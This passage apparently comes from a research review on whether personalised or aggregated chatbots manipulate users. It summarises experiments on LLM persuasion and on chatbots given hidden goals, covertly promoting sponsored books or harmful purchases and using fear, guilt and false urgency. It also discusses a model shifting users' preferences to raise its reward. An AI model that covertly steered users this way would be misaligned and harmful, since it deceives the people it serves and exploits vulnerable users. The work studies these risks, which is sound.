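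Susser and colleagues test this account with two stories about someone who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. In the first, friends parade martinis in front of her until she gives in. They have made her want something she has reason to avoid, but Susser and colleagues say this wasn't manipulation, because she knew what they were doing. In the second, friends secretly arrange for her to see articles about the calories in alcohol, and she stays sober. Susser and colleagues count this as manipulation, even though her decision is better by her own standards.

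Michael Klenk, who also writes on online manipulation, sees manipulation as careless influence, so the fault lies in the influencer's attitude. The manipulator wants a person to think or do something and doesn't care whether the method helps that person see good reasons for it. The influence may be hidden or open, and the manipulator doesn't have to wish anyone harm.

### Applying them to both models

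Suppose an operator on commission did design its model to mention the parents of the borrower who is in debt to them, just as she hesitates over a loan she can't afford. This is manipulation on all three accounts. The influence is hidden, because she doesn't know why her parents came up at that moment. Her guilt may be appropriate, but the model has led her to treat it as a reason to sign, which it isn't. And the operator wants her signature whether or not she has any reason to give it.

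The accounts lead to different conclusions when the details change. If the model announced that it was about to use her guilt to sell her a loan, Susser and colleagues would no longer call it manipulation, because they think manipulation has to be hidden, but Noggle and Klenk still could. If it secretly used the same guilt to keep her away from a casino, Susser and colleagues would call it manipulation, as with the articles about calories, but Noggle's account gives no obvious reason to object.

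An aggregated model may give everyone the neutral answer because raters preferred it. Few users know how preference training works, but that alone does not make its influence hidden, by the reasoning Susser and colleagues apply to the pictures of diseased lungs on cigarette packets. Smokers don't know the psychology behind the pictures, but they correctly assume that health officials put them there to discourage smoking. The influence would be hidden if the alcohol industry had secretly paid for the pictures to get smokers to drink instead. Similarly, a user who assumes that a chatbot talks in a way most people found helpful is roughly right. If the developer had secretly set the default to favour a sponsor's loans, the user would be badly wrong, and the model would be manipulating a billion people at once. The fault would lie in the secrecy, since a default with no hidden purpose would make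 people just as alike.

Noggle's account doesn't count the ordinary default as manipulation either. A tone less direct than a user would have preferred doesn't give them a false belief or a misplaced emotion. A model that made one side of an open question sound settled would give users a false belief, but unless its developers intended that, they would have made an error rather than manipulated anyone.

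Klenk's account gives Gârbacea the most support. Developers who train a model to win approval, without caring whether its answers give people good reasons, are careless in his sense. If a model trained on pooled ratings learned to flatter everyone, it could therefore count as manipulative. But tuning a model to one person's ratings can also teach it to flatter, as happened in the PRISM-X experiment. On Klenk's account, the verdict depends on what the training rewards, not on whether the ratings are pooled.

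Gârbacea writes of "forcing" users into systems built for the majority, which suggests a complaint about lost options. In Susser and colleagues' terms, taking options away is closer to coercion than to manipulation. Even "coercion" seems too strong while people can ask for another tone or try a rival product. She also objects that such systems impose norms "without acknowledgment", which comes close to hidden influence. Developers could answer that objection by publishing the norms. Some already publish documents setting out their chatbots' values and priorities, as *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) describes, but a model would homogenise its users just as much even if all its norms were published.

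### Why intention matters

Whether narrowing answers in this way is manipulation depends largely on what someone intended. Susser and colleagues count an influence as manipulation only if someone meant it to be hidden. Without such a condition, language and fashion would count as manipulation too, since both shape what people want in ways they rarely notice.

The same answer can be manipulative from one company and innocent from another, depending on why each chose it. Suppose two companies' chatbots give an identical, bland overview of personal loans. One company uses it because its raters liked it best. The other is manipulating its customers, since it tried several versions and kept this one because customers who read it stopped comparing interest rates.

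AI makes the condition hard to apply, because training can produce a manipulative method that nobody planned. In Carroll and colleagues' example, the operator of the system that converted Bob to conspiracy theories might never have learned why its ratings rose. Susser and colleagues partly allow for this with the idea of a manipulative *practice*, a strategy that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. An operator that ignored a well-known risk could be guilty of such a practice.

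One could also ignore the operator's plans and ask why training kept the behaviour. If the reason was the behaviour's effect on people's judgement, the system manipulates them whether or not anyone planned it. Bob's system is manipulative by this test, but an ordinary aggregated model is not. Training kept that model's neutral answer because raters preferred it on first reading, not because it made people more alike.

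Suppose a developer trained an aggregated model on its users' satisfaction over many months. The model couldn't fit its answers to each user, but it could raise its ratings by gradually shifting users' preferences towards the answers it already gives. It would then earn its reward by homogenising its users, and Gârbacea's phrase would be accurate. A personalised model would have less need to do this because it could adapt to the user instead, though Bob's case shows that it might still gain from doing so. Standard preference training doesn't create this incentive, because it scores single answers against choices that raters have already made.

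### Harm to a public

Homogenisation could be bad without being manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish the harm in a manipulative process, which is there even if the attempt fails, from the harm in its outcome. A shared default might do only the second kind of harm, and that harm might fall on the public as a whole rather than on any one person. Each user could get a better answer than they would have found alone, while the public lost some of the variety in its answers.

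One possible loss is variety. Ghosh and colleagues argue that a chatbot speaking in a single authoritative voice narrows its users' political views and compresses cultural differences. Their paper reviews existing research, and experiments are needed to measure how far people do converge. As a remedy, they propose showing several personas side by side, so that everyone sees the same disagreement and the system needs no user profile.

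Shared mistakes are a more precise worry. In his jury theorem of 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet proved that if people are each more likely than not to judge a factual question correctly, and they judge it independently, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. With 101 people who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If they all instead repeat the answer of one model that is right 90% of the time, each person becomes more accurate, but the majority's accuracy falls from about 98% to 90%.

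This can happen even if only some people defer to the model. If a fraction *f* of people repeat its answer and the rest judge for themselves, only (1 − *f*) × 60% of people are right whenever the model is wrong, which is less than half if *f* is more than one in six.

The calculation makes the world without AI look better than it is, because people share newspapers and teachers and are far from independent. A model that was right 99% of the time would also beat the independent majority. The calculation is also weaker as an argument for personalisation because, under Gârbacea's limits, personalised models would all make the same factual mistakes in different tones. Several independently built models would help more, provided they didn't learn the same errors from similar data.

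People might also object that they were never consulted. A small number of raters and a company's staff decide how a model discusses contested questions with a billion users. This objection is about legitimacy, so it would hold even if the norms were sensible and public. Personalisation partly answers it by letting users choose their own style, but the company would still decide which features may vary. Gârbacea wants open deliberation about those limits and a right to contest them. The same procedure could set the norms of a shared default equally well.

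None of these harms is unique to aggregated models. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) stress in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* that manipulating individuals also affects society, and Titova's challenger harms a whole electorate.

### What a shared default is good for

A shared default lets people compare answers, which Titova's voters couldn't do with their private messages. A journalist who asks an aggregated model about loans gets roughly the same answer as everyone else, so if it favours a sponsor, one person's discovery protects the others. Someone who tests a personalised model may see only the answers given to people like them. Gârbacea accepts that shared standards make systems easier to hold accountable, but replies that her limits on personalisation would preserve the important standards, and that current systems already behave inconsistently across users. Both points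 are reasonable, but auditors would still have to check that personalisation had changed only the emphasis of each user's answers and not their substance.

A shared source also supports common knowledge, which is what people know and know that others know too. Two neighbours arguing about a planning rule make more progress if each can expect the other to have read the same account. Gârbacea lists the erosion of common knowledge among the risks of personalisation.

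Some convergence is no loss, as when people who held a dozen different wrong beliefs about compound interest all come to hold the right one. How they got there still matters, because they can catch the model's next mistake only if they understand the calculation rather than merely repeat it.

This last reply doesn't work for the three-answer example. Direct, neutral and hedged answers can all be accurate, so there is no correct tone for people to converge on, and letting the tone vary does little harm. Value-laden topics are harder, because a neutral tone can itself be a position that some users reject. Gârbacea would allow personalisation there only with explicit transparency, user control and active checks against reinforcing bias, which is much more restrictive than letting each person's model agree with them.

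## Controlled experiments: does a profile make an AI more persuasive?

The objection to personalised models is much weaker if a profile adds little to a model's persuasiveness. The direct test compares the same model with and without a profile, but several of the best-known results come from other comparisons, such as a model with a profile against a human, or a message that suits the reader against one written for somebody else.

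### Written messages

Psychologists have reported some of the most encouraging results for tailoring. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) cites four studies by Matz and her co-authors in which ChatGPT's messages did better when they matched the reader's psychological profile. In one test, ChatGPT wrote one iPhone advert for outgoing people and another for reserved people, and more outgoing readers tended to prefer the first. Of 33 such effects, 20 were statistically significant. But most of the tests compared messages written for different kinds of people. They show that readers differ in what appeals to them, which must be true for tailoring to work, but they don't show that a tailored message beats a good one written for everyone.

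The last of the four studies did include generic adverts. People who saw an advert for a weekend in Rome that suited their personality said they would pay $117 more for the trip than people who saw a generic one. A tailored advert for trainers had no clear advantage. ChatGPT wrote the generic adverts from a one-line request, so the study didn't compare the tailored adverts with strong generic ones.

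*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) asked 8,587 people for basic facts such as their age, gender and party, and had GPT-4 write 200-word messages on four American political issues. One group read messages tailored using up to nine of these facts, another read messages tailored to false facts, and a third read the best generic messages GPT-4 could write. Averaged over the four issues, the tailored messages moved opinion by 4.83 percentage points compared with a control group, the falsely tailored ones by 3.12 and the generic ones by 6.20.

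On average, the gap between tailored and generic messages could be due to chance, but the results differed widely between issues. On sanctions against China, generic messages moved opinion by 11.94 percentage points and tailored ones by 7.29. On support for NATO, the figures were 8.37 and 5.62. On digital privacy, tailored messages moved opinion slightly more than generic ones (8.02 against 6.37), but that difference could also be due to chance, and messages tailored to false facts about the person did just as well (8.03). Giving GPT-4 more facts about a person didn't reliably make its messages more persuasive.

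Hackenburg and Margetts suggest three reasons. The best case for a policy may appeal to nearly everyone, whatever their age or party. GPT-4 may inaccurately represent what particular groups believe. Preference training may also have reduced each group to one typical opinion, so that a message for a Democrat is written for a stereotype of Democrats. If the last explanation is right, the narrowing that critics dislike in aggregated models also made GPT-4 worse at microtargeting.

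Teeny and Matz objected in a published letter that the profiles were too thin. They thought a null result was unsurprising with simple demographic facts, and that richer psychological information would work better. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, answered that party, race, age and gender strongly shape political attitudes, and that real campaigns can get these facts more easily than personality scores. They agreed, though, that personalisation might work with better data or a more complex method. The objection seems stronger for chatbots than for campaigns, since a year of conversations could reveal someone's personality as well as their party.

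Tappin and colleagues (2023) had used a different method and found a clearer gain from targeting. They first tested messages on people, then used machine learning to work out which ones persuaded which groups. According to Hackenburg and Margetts, the targeted messages were significantly more persuasive than untargeted ones, but only on some issues. This method was based on people's measured responses, whereas GPT-4 had to infer what would persuade someone from a list of their traits. A company with records of how millions of users responded to its chatbot would have data more like that of Tappin and colleagues.

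Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, ran two experiments with 3,681 Americans, one about immigration and one about teachers' political views in the classroom. GPT-4's messages generally moved opinion by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and personalised messages did no better than generic ones. The experiments could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 points, so they could have missed a smaller gain. Some participants had a six-turn conversation instead, but the model that argued with them directly also had their background data. No group had the same conversation without the data, so these experiments can't show what a profile adds to a conversation.

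Meguellati and colleagues showed 400 people adverts designed for particular personality traits. People chose a language model's adverts 51.1% of the time and human experts' adverts 48.9% of the time, which shows that the model could match the experts at tailoring. Because both sets of adverts were tailored, the experiment doesn't show whether tailoring made them more persuasive.

### Donations and real adverts

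Because survey answers have no financial consequences, some researchers have measured what people do with their money. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed people social media posts from six cancer charities and let them divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 and human writers each wrote generic posts and posts for 24 kinds of reader, defined by age, gender, politics and religiosity. A falsely personalised post was written for the opposite of the reader's profile, so an older, religious, right-leaning man might see one meant for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman.

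In Caffier and colleagues' first experiment, with 658 people, falsely personalised posts did worse. In their second, with 642, accurate personalisation helped. The first result matters to operators with unreliable profiles, because using a wrong profile may be less effective than using none. The second suggests that even a profile with little information can help. However, participants saw all six posts on one page, where a poor fit may stand out more than in an ordinary feed, and a ten-cent bonus is a weak test of generosity. GPT-4.5's posts also raised slightly more money than the human ones.

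Paid surveys also guarantee that people read the message. For *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues instead bought adverts on Meta's platforms in the United Kingdom. They ran separate campaigns for women, men, adults aged 18 to 24 and adults over 55. Each campaign compared an image with no text, a general text and three texts tailored to the group. One adapted its tone to the group, another added themes meant to interest it, and the third stressed parts of the original article that might appeal to it.

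The tailored adverts didn't significantly increase engagement (likes, comments, shares and saves), and some did worse than the general text. Surveys predicted these results poorly. When older adults judged which advert would suit people like themselves, they favoured the one kind of tailoring that significantly reduced engagement among older adults.

This was a realistic test of advertising but not a clean test of persuasion. Meta's system chose which members of each group saw an advert, so the groups weren't truly random, and whether someone clicked may not show whether they changed their mind. The "profile" was also a single fact, such as being a woman.

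El Fraihi and colleagues did find that tailored wording could shift who saw an advert by up to 8% towards the intended group, even when the advertiser gave no targeting instructions. This happens because Meta's software uses an advert's text to select who sees it. Personalised wording may therefore help a message reach its audience even if it makes the message no more convincing.

### What the 64.4% figure means

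*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people debated either GPT-4 or another person for about ten minutes. In half of the conditions, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants argued for a randomly assigned side and rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time, which is the most widely quoted number on personalised AI.

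The 64.4% leaves out cases where the two were equally persuasive, and it restates an odds ratio. A participant's odds of ending with a higher level of agreement were 1.81 times as high after debating GPT-4 with personal data as after debating a human without it. Odds of 1.81 to 1 correspond to a probability of

1.81 / (1 + 1.81) = 64.4%.

This number would be 50% if the two opponents were equally persuasive, so it doesn't mean that GPT-4 was 64% more persuasive. In a simpler analysis, the advantage over humans was 0.36 points on the five-point scale.

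More importantly, the comparison is between GPT-4 with personal data and a human without it, so two things differ at once. GPT-4 *without* the data had odds 1.219 times those of a human, a difference that could be due to chance. The estimated effect of giving GPT-4 the data is therefore an odds ratio of about 1.49 (1.812 ÷ 1.219).

Because of a calculation error, the original article reported this effect as statistically significant, with a P value of 0.04. In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) give a P value of 0.07 and a 95% confidence interval from 2.9% lower odds to 127.6% higher, and say that the comparison can't conclusively establish an advantage for personalisation. By the same conversion as before, GPT-4 with the data would beat GPT-4 without it in about 60% of non-tied cases, with a plausible range from 49% to 69%.

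Each version of GPT-4 took part in only 150 debates, too few to distinguish a large gain in persuasiveness from no gain. The experiment was also an unusual test of persuasion, because participants tended to move towards the side they had been told to argue in every condition except GPT-4 with personal data. The data may therefore have helped GPT-4 stop participants from persuading themselves of their assigned position, rather than win them over to its own.

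Giving the same six facts to human debaters didn't make them more persuasive. Salvi and colleagues compared features such as tone and analytical language in GPT-4's arguments, and these looked much the same with and without the facts. If the facts did help GPT-4, they probably affected its choice of arguments more than its style.

### Three ways to personalise a conversation

A much larger project came close to isolating the effect of a profile. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which appeared in *Science* in December 2025, studied 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers personalised them in three ways:

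- They added the person's starting opinion, and the reasons the person had written for it, to the model's prompt.
- They fine-tuned models on persuasive conversations, about half of which came with this information and nine further facts, such as age, party and trust in AI.
- They trained a reward model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would shift a person's opinion most, and gave it the same information about some participants when it chose.

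Personalisation added 0.43 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). The gain was similar for all three methods and never exceeded 1 percentage point. The third method is the most informative because it used direct evidence of what had persuaded people in more than 56,000 earlier conversations. It is closer to the approach of Tappin and colleagues than to asking GPT-4 to guess what a 50-year-old conservative might like.

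A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.34 percentage points. An instruction to present facts and evidence raised that to 10.60 points, more than five times the gain from personalisation. The persuasive effects of two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in how OpenAI had trained them after the initial stage were 3.50 points apart.

Two of the instructions told the model to tailor its approach, one by appealing to the person's moral values and the other by drawing out the person's views before arguing. Both did significantly worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive. In these short political conversations, the models did better by presenting evidence than by adapting to the person, though values and listening may still matter in other settings.

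The gain of 0.43 percentage points is small, though probably real. The three results don't contradict one another, because Argyle and colleagues could not have detected a gain that small, and it lies within the wide range of effects compatible with Salvi and colleagues' results.

### Signals from the body

A person's attention and mood can change during a conversation, while demographic facts mostly stay the same. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could use bodily signals that people didn't know they were giving it. Twenty-four people wore virtual-reality headsets that measured their heart rate and pupil size, and each had four conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion they held. In half the conversations, the model received these measurements after every turn and adapted its tone without mentioning them.

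When participants didn't know about the sensing, they rated the adaptive model 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness, compared with 2.33 for the other version. Across all the conversations, their opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the model's position with sensing than without, on a seven-point scale. They moved towards it in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without. The 0.57-point difference is about a tenth of the scale, which would be far more than the 0.43 percentage points in the political conversations. But the confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 1.07 points, or roughly 1% to 18% of the scale, so the true effect could be modest.

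It is also unclear whether the signals themselves made the adaptive version more persuasive. That version received an extra instruction to work out the person's state and choose a suitable tone. In a preliminary test, judges noticed emotional adaptation in 15% of their judgements when the model had only the instruction, and in nearly all of them when it also had the data. This shows that the data changed the replies, but not that the model identified anyone's emotions correctly. The adaptive version also asked fewer questions. It may have been more persuasive because it made more statements, which any chatbot could do without sensors. Giving the model another person's heart rate would help to test this, because that should remove any benefit of reading the user accurately but not the benefit of a more assertive style.

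After participants learned about the sensing halfway through, the adaptive version's lead in rated persuasiveness shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33. Wei and colleagues can't separate the effect of disclosure from that of the two earlier conversations. They also found no clear sign that disclosure reduced the effect on opinions, so it may make people warier of a persuader without making them harder to persuade.

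### How persuasive a model is without a profile

Newer models are very persuasive without a profile. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with several groups of people. In the policy debates, the models had instructions to provide information. Across the first two experiments, the models moved opinion by 13.9 percentage points compared with a chat about an unrelated topic. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved it by 8.3 points, even though they had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

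The models' main advantage seems to be how much they can write. They averaged 294 words per reply and responded almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held a model to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its effect fell by 4.2 percentage points, and it did no better than coached debaters. That drop is about ten times the gain from personalisation in the 2025 experiments.

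The number of claims a model makes may also help to explain why profiles add so little. A model at full speed made about 37 factual claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues suggest that more claims may raise the chance that people come across the arguments they find most convincing, though their data can't separate this from other explanations. Suppose each claim has a 5% chance of being decisive for a particular person. Twelve claims would include at least one decisive claim 46% of the time, and 37 claims would 85% of the time. A profile that identified the decisive argument in advance would help a persuader much more if they had room for only a few claims.

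Models can also persuade people to donate money. After talking to Claude Opus 4.6, people gave Save the Children 21.3 pence more of a £1 bonus than people who had chatted about something else. Professional canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the same charity for years, increased donations by 6.6 pence.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy debates, the models' effect on opinions among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the earlier experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. A single conversation therefore seems to have a small lasting effect, and a chatbot's long-term influence may depend on how often people return to it.

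These results weaken the objection to personalised models in one respect, because removing the profile would leave nearly all of the measured persuasive power in place. But they don't vindicate the shared default, because an aggregated model could use the same large volume of claims on a billion people, and those claims need not be true. In the 2025 experiments, one version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use information, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the 2026 experiments, people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false. Persuading people with sound evidence isn't manipulation in the ordinary sense, but making many claims without regard for whether they are true comes close to Klenk's idea of careless influence.

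### Why the results seem to conflict

The experiments differ in what the model knew, what it competed against and what the researchers counted as persuasion.

| Experiment | What the model knew | What it competed against | Measure | Effect of the profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Up to nine demographic and political facts | GPT-4's best generic message | Opinion | 1.4 pp lower, possibly chance |
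| Argyle and colleagues, written messages | Demographics and political views | Generic GPT-4 message | Opinion | No clear difference |
| Salvi and colleagues, corrected | Six demographic facts | GPT-4 without them | Agreement from 1 to 5 | 48.7% higher odds, possibly chance |
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | Starting opinion, reasons and, in some cases, nine further facts | Models without this information | Opinion | 0.43 pp higher |
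| Caffier and colleagues, second experiment | Age, gender, politics and religiosity | Generic posts | Donations, reactions and ratings | A gain |
| El Fraihi and colleagues | Age group or gender | General advert | Engagement | No significant gain |
| Wei and colleagues | Heart rate and pupil size | Model without them | Rated persuasiveness; opinion | 1.42 and 0.57 points higher on seven-point scales |

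The choice of measure probably explains part of the disagreement. People can find a message well suited to them without changing their minds, and in Wei and colleagues' study the effect on ratings was more than twice the effect on opinions. For instance, *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* based its estimate on ratings. Hackenburg and Margetts made a similar point when they contrasted their direct measure of attitude change with the measures used in several studies that Teeny and Matz had cited.

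Pooling the results doesn't solve this problem. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) included seven studies that variously measured changes in attitude, intentions, compliance, support for policies and how effective people thought a message was. An average over such different outcomes is hard to interpret.

Richer profiles might make an AI more persuasive, but adding more facts of the same kind doesn't seem to. Hackenburg and Margetts found no reliable benefit from giving GPT-4 nine facts instead of one, and the more elaborate methods in the 2025 experiments did about as well as adding a few lines to the prompt. One likely reason, which Hackenburg and Margetts find in earlier research, is that demographic groups respond to political messages in broadly similar ways. Profiles based on personality or bodily signals have produced larger gains in some studies,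 but those studies were smaller, and several used ratings or weak comparisons.

The strength of the untailored messages used for comparison matters just as much. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, and Wei and colleagues also limited their model to two sentences at a time. Both models had little room for evidence, so choosing the right argument may have mattered more. In the 2025 political conversations, models had room to make many arguments, and the profile added little. This explanation fits the conversations fairly well, but it fits the written messages less well. Tailoring helped the very short charity posts and the Rome advert, but not the short adverts on Meta. An experiment that varied both message length and access to a profile could test the explanation directly.

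Together, the results suggest that giving a capable model someone's demographic details and starting opinion adds between zero and one percentage point to its average persuasive effect in a political conversation. They are much less informative about profiles that describe someone's personality, current mood or personal history.

### What these experiments can't rule out

Every conversation involves some tailoring, because people reveal things about themselves as they talk. If someone says she opposes a new tax because her shop barely breaks even, this shows which argument the model must answer. In the 2025 experiments, the simplest form of personalisation gave the model the person's opinion and their reasons for it, which people tend to bring up in a political discussion anyway. The 0.43 pp therefore measures the effect of knowing some facts in advance, which is only part of the effect of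 adapting to the person.

The full value could be much larger. In the same experiments, a conversation was 2.94 to 3.60 pp more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Some of that advantage may come from answering the person's own objections, and some from the greater length of a conversation. Researchers could separate the two by having some participants read a conversation the model had already had with someone else. If adapting to the individual matters a lot, reading that conversation should be much less persuasive than having a live one of the same length.

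This limits what a ban on stored profiles could achieve. It also means the experiments can't show that profiles are harmless, because they compare a little tailoring with slightly more tailoring.

The profiles also contained little information, and the conversations were short. A person might answer six questions, talk to the model for ten minutes and never use it again, so these experiments couldn't test whether longer use would make the model more persuasive through better timing and greater trust.

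Changes in opinion may also be a poor guide to changes in behaviour. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses. Talking to a model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Supplying information about the issue, for example, was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight ways to get people to sign.

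The researchers found almost no correlation between effects on people's opinions and effects on their actions. The estimate is imprecise because one experiment compared only 15 conditions and the other eight, but the poor performance of information is direct evidence that the two effects can differ. If the best way to change people's opinions differs from the best way to make them act, a profile might also help more with one than the other. These experiments didn't test personalisation, so the size of any such difference is unknown.

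They do suggest that a profile could help a campaign choose whom to contact. The models changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support a cause, but they increased signatures mainly among people who did. A campaign that wanted signatures could use profiles to find its sympathisers and send them all the same message. An experiment that compares tailored with generic wording would miss this benefit because it holds the audience fixed.

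Finally, an average gain of 0.43 pp could hide a much larger effect on a few vulnerable people, as in the example of the bad loan. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* criticises research on digital platforms for focusing on averages, and cites a large field experiment in which social media campaigns had no average effect but mobilised particular subgroups. Hackenburg and Margetts looked for such differences and found only that people aged 46 or over responded more to tailored messages than younger people did.

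Age and education are poor stand-ins for the weaknesses that critics worry about, such as addiction, a recent bereavement or heavy debt. The experiments used general samples and mostly covered public issues. Wei and colleagues chose everyday opinions and avoided personal decisions about health, money or safety. Such limits protect participants, but they exclude cases like the indebted borrower, whose guilt about her parents might matter far more than her age or party.

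## Controlled experiments: manipulation, trust and disclosure over repeated use

We can't learn much about manipulation from persuasion experiments, because a chatbot that moves someone's opinion by ten points may have given them good reasons. Some experiments come closer to the case of the indebted borrower. They give a chatbot a hidden goal and test whether it can lead people into a choice that benefits somebody else. Others have people talk to a chatbot for days or weeks, to test whether they trust it more and tell it more about themselves if it remembers them. Researchers have hardly combined the two designs. The chatbots with hidden goals had the same kind of information about everyone, and those that remembered people had no goal that conflicted with their users' interests.

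### How often a model manipulates and how often it works

Google DeepMind published the largest of these experiments in March 2026. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. They measured process by how often the model used manipulative tactics (its "propensity") and outcome by how often people changed their beliefs or took some action (its "efficacy").

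Participants first gave their view of a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two food supplements. The researchers then assigned them at random to one of three conditions:

- They read cards that favoured one option.
- They talked to the model, which had a hidden goal of promoting one option and instructions not to deceive them or invent anything.
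- They talked to the model while it pursued the same kind of goal under instructions to use manipulative tactics.

Afterwards they gave their view again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a cash bonus.

A second model checked the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies from the model with manipulative instructions and 8.8% of replies from the model with only a hidden goal. So a hidden goal was enough to produce some manipulation. In separate conversations with simulated participants, the rate was 22.3% when the model had a hidden goal and 1.9% when its only task was to help someone decide.

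The manipulative instructions made less difference to the outcome. Among people who started out against the promoted option, these shares switched to it:

| Topic | Cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On public policy, the instructions more than tripled the rate of manipulative replies, but the 3-point difference in switching could be due to chance. The difference in finance could also be due to chance, though the instructions did make people more likely to strengthen a financial view they already held. On health, the instructions clearly increased switching, but the researchers counted manipulative tactics only in the policy conversations. They conclude that how often a model manipulates doesn't reliably predict how often it succeeds.

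People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in conversations where it maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources of information. No tactic was significantly associated with what people did afterwards. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting. The count of tactics was also imprecise, because the checking model was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% on a set of difficult ones. Such errors could hide a real link between tactics and success.

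Another weakness is that the outcome measure counts everyone who shifted, whatever the reason. Someone who chose the safe fund after a sound explanation of risk counts the same as someone who was frightened into it. Comparing the model with the cards also mixes the effect of the model's hidden goal with the effect of having a conversation. Comparing the two groups that talked to the model better isolates the effect of manipulation, and those groups mostly differed little.

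In the policy and health studies, people in India were more likely than those in the other two countries to commit themselves or their money, even though their existing beliefs strengthened less.

The researchers didn't vary user profiles, and they leave highly personalised techniques to future work. Their results are evidence against assuming that an aggregated model is safe, because a model can use manipulative tactics without a user profile, but they can't show whether a profile would make those tactics more effective.

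### Sponsored books and harmful purchases

Companies have more obvious reasons to steer purchases than opinions. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the search results as sponsored, so someone unaffected by promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

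When an ordinary search page listed sponsored books first, 22.4% of people chose one. The figure was similar, at 26.8%, for a chatbot that also showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally. When the researchers told the chatbot to promote the sponsored books, the figure rose to 61.2%. The extra influence therefore came from the model's instructions, not the chat format. Adding "Sponsored" labels and a warning lowered the figure only to 55.5%, a drop that could be due to chance. When the chatbot was told to hide its intentions, fewer people chose a sponsored book (40.7%), but only 14.6% reported any bias.

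The chatbots seem to have worked largely by making the alternatives less appealing. Warnings about the other books and flat descriptions of them were the best predictors of a sponsored choice. Tailoring the pitch to the shopper was a weaker predictor. These results don't measure how much a profile of the shopper helps, because the researchers let the models choose their own tactics and didn't compare chatbots that knew more about the shopper with ones that knew less. The researchers suspect that a real advertiser could do even better by matching products to people instead of promoting them at random.

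The stakes were low. When offered $1 in place of their book, only 30% to 39% of people kept the book, although books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average. People whom the chatbot had persuaded kept their books about as often as everyone else, which Salvi and colleagues take as a sign of real conviction. But if most people would swap the book for a dollar, they can't have cared much which one they chose, and that may be why they were easy to steer. A borrower choosing a loan might resist more. It is also hard to say that ending up with a different well-reviewed novel harmed anyone.

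In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 people to imagine themselves in situations such as buying a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work. Each situation had one good option and three designed to be harmful, such as a product that might not exist or a cheap one with a costly subscription. Participants then talked to a version of GPT-4o set up either to help them or to secretly promote one of the harmful options.

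In the financial scenarios, about 60% of decisions moved to a harmful option after a conversation with a manipulative chatbot, compared with 28% or 36% after a conversation with a helpful one (the article gives both figures). In the emotional scenarios, about 42% did so with the manipulative chatbot and 13% with the helpful one. Giving the chatbot a list of established psychological tactics made almost no difference to how often people switched to a harmful option, which fits DeepMind's finding that more manipulation doesn't necessarily bring more success. Most participants still rated the manipulative chatbots as helpful.

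All the chatbots in this experiment, including the helpful one, had the participant's personality scores, so the results show the effect of a hidden goal in a model that already has a profile of the user. People with lower self-esteem were somewhat more likely to make harmful financial choices, which suggests that a profile could at least help an operator pick its targets.

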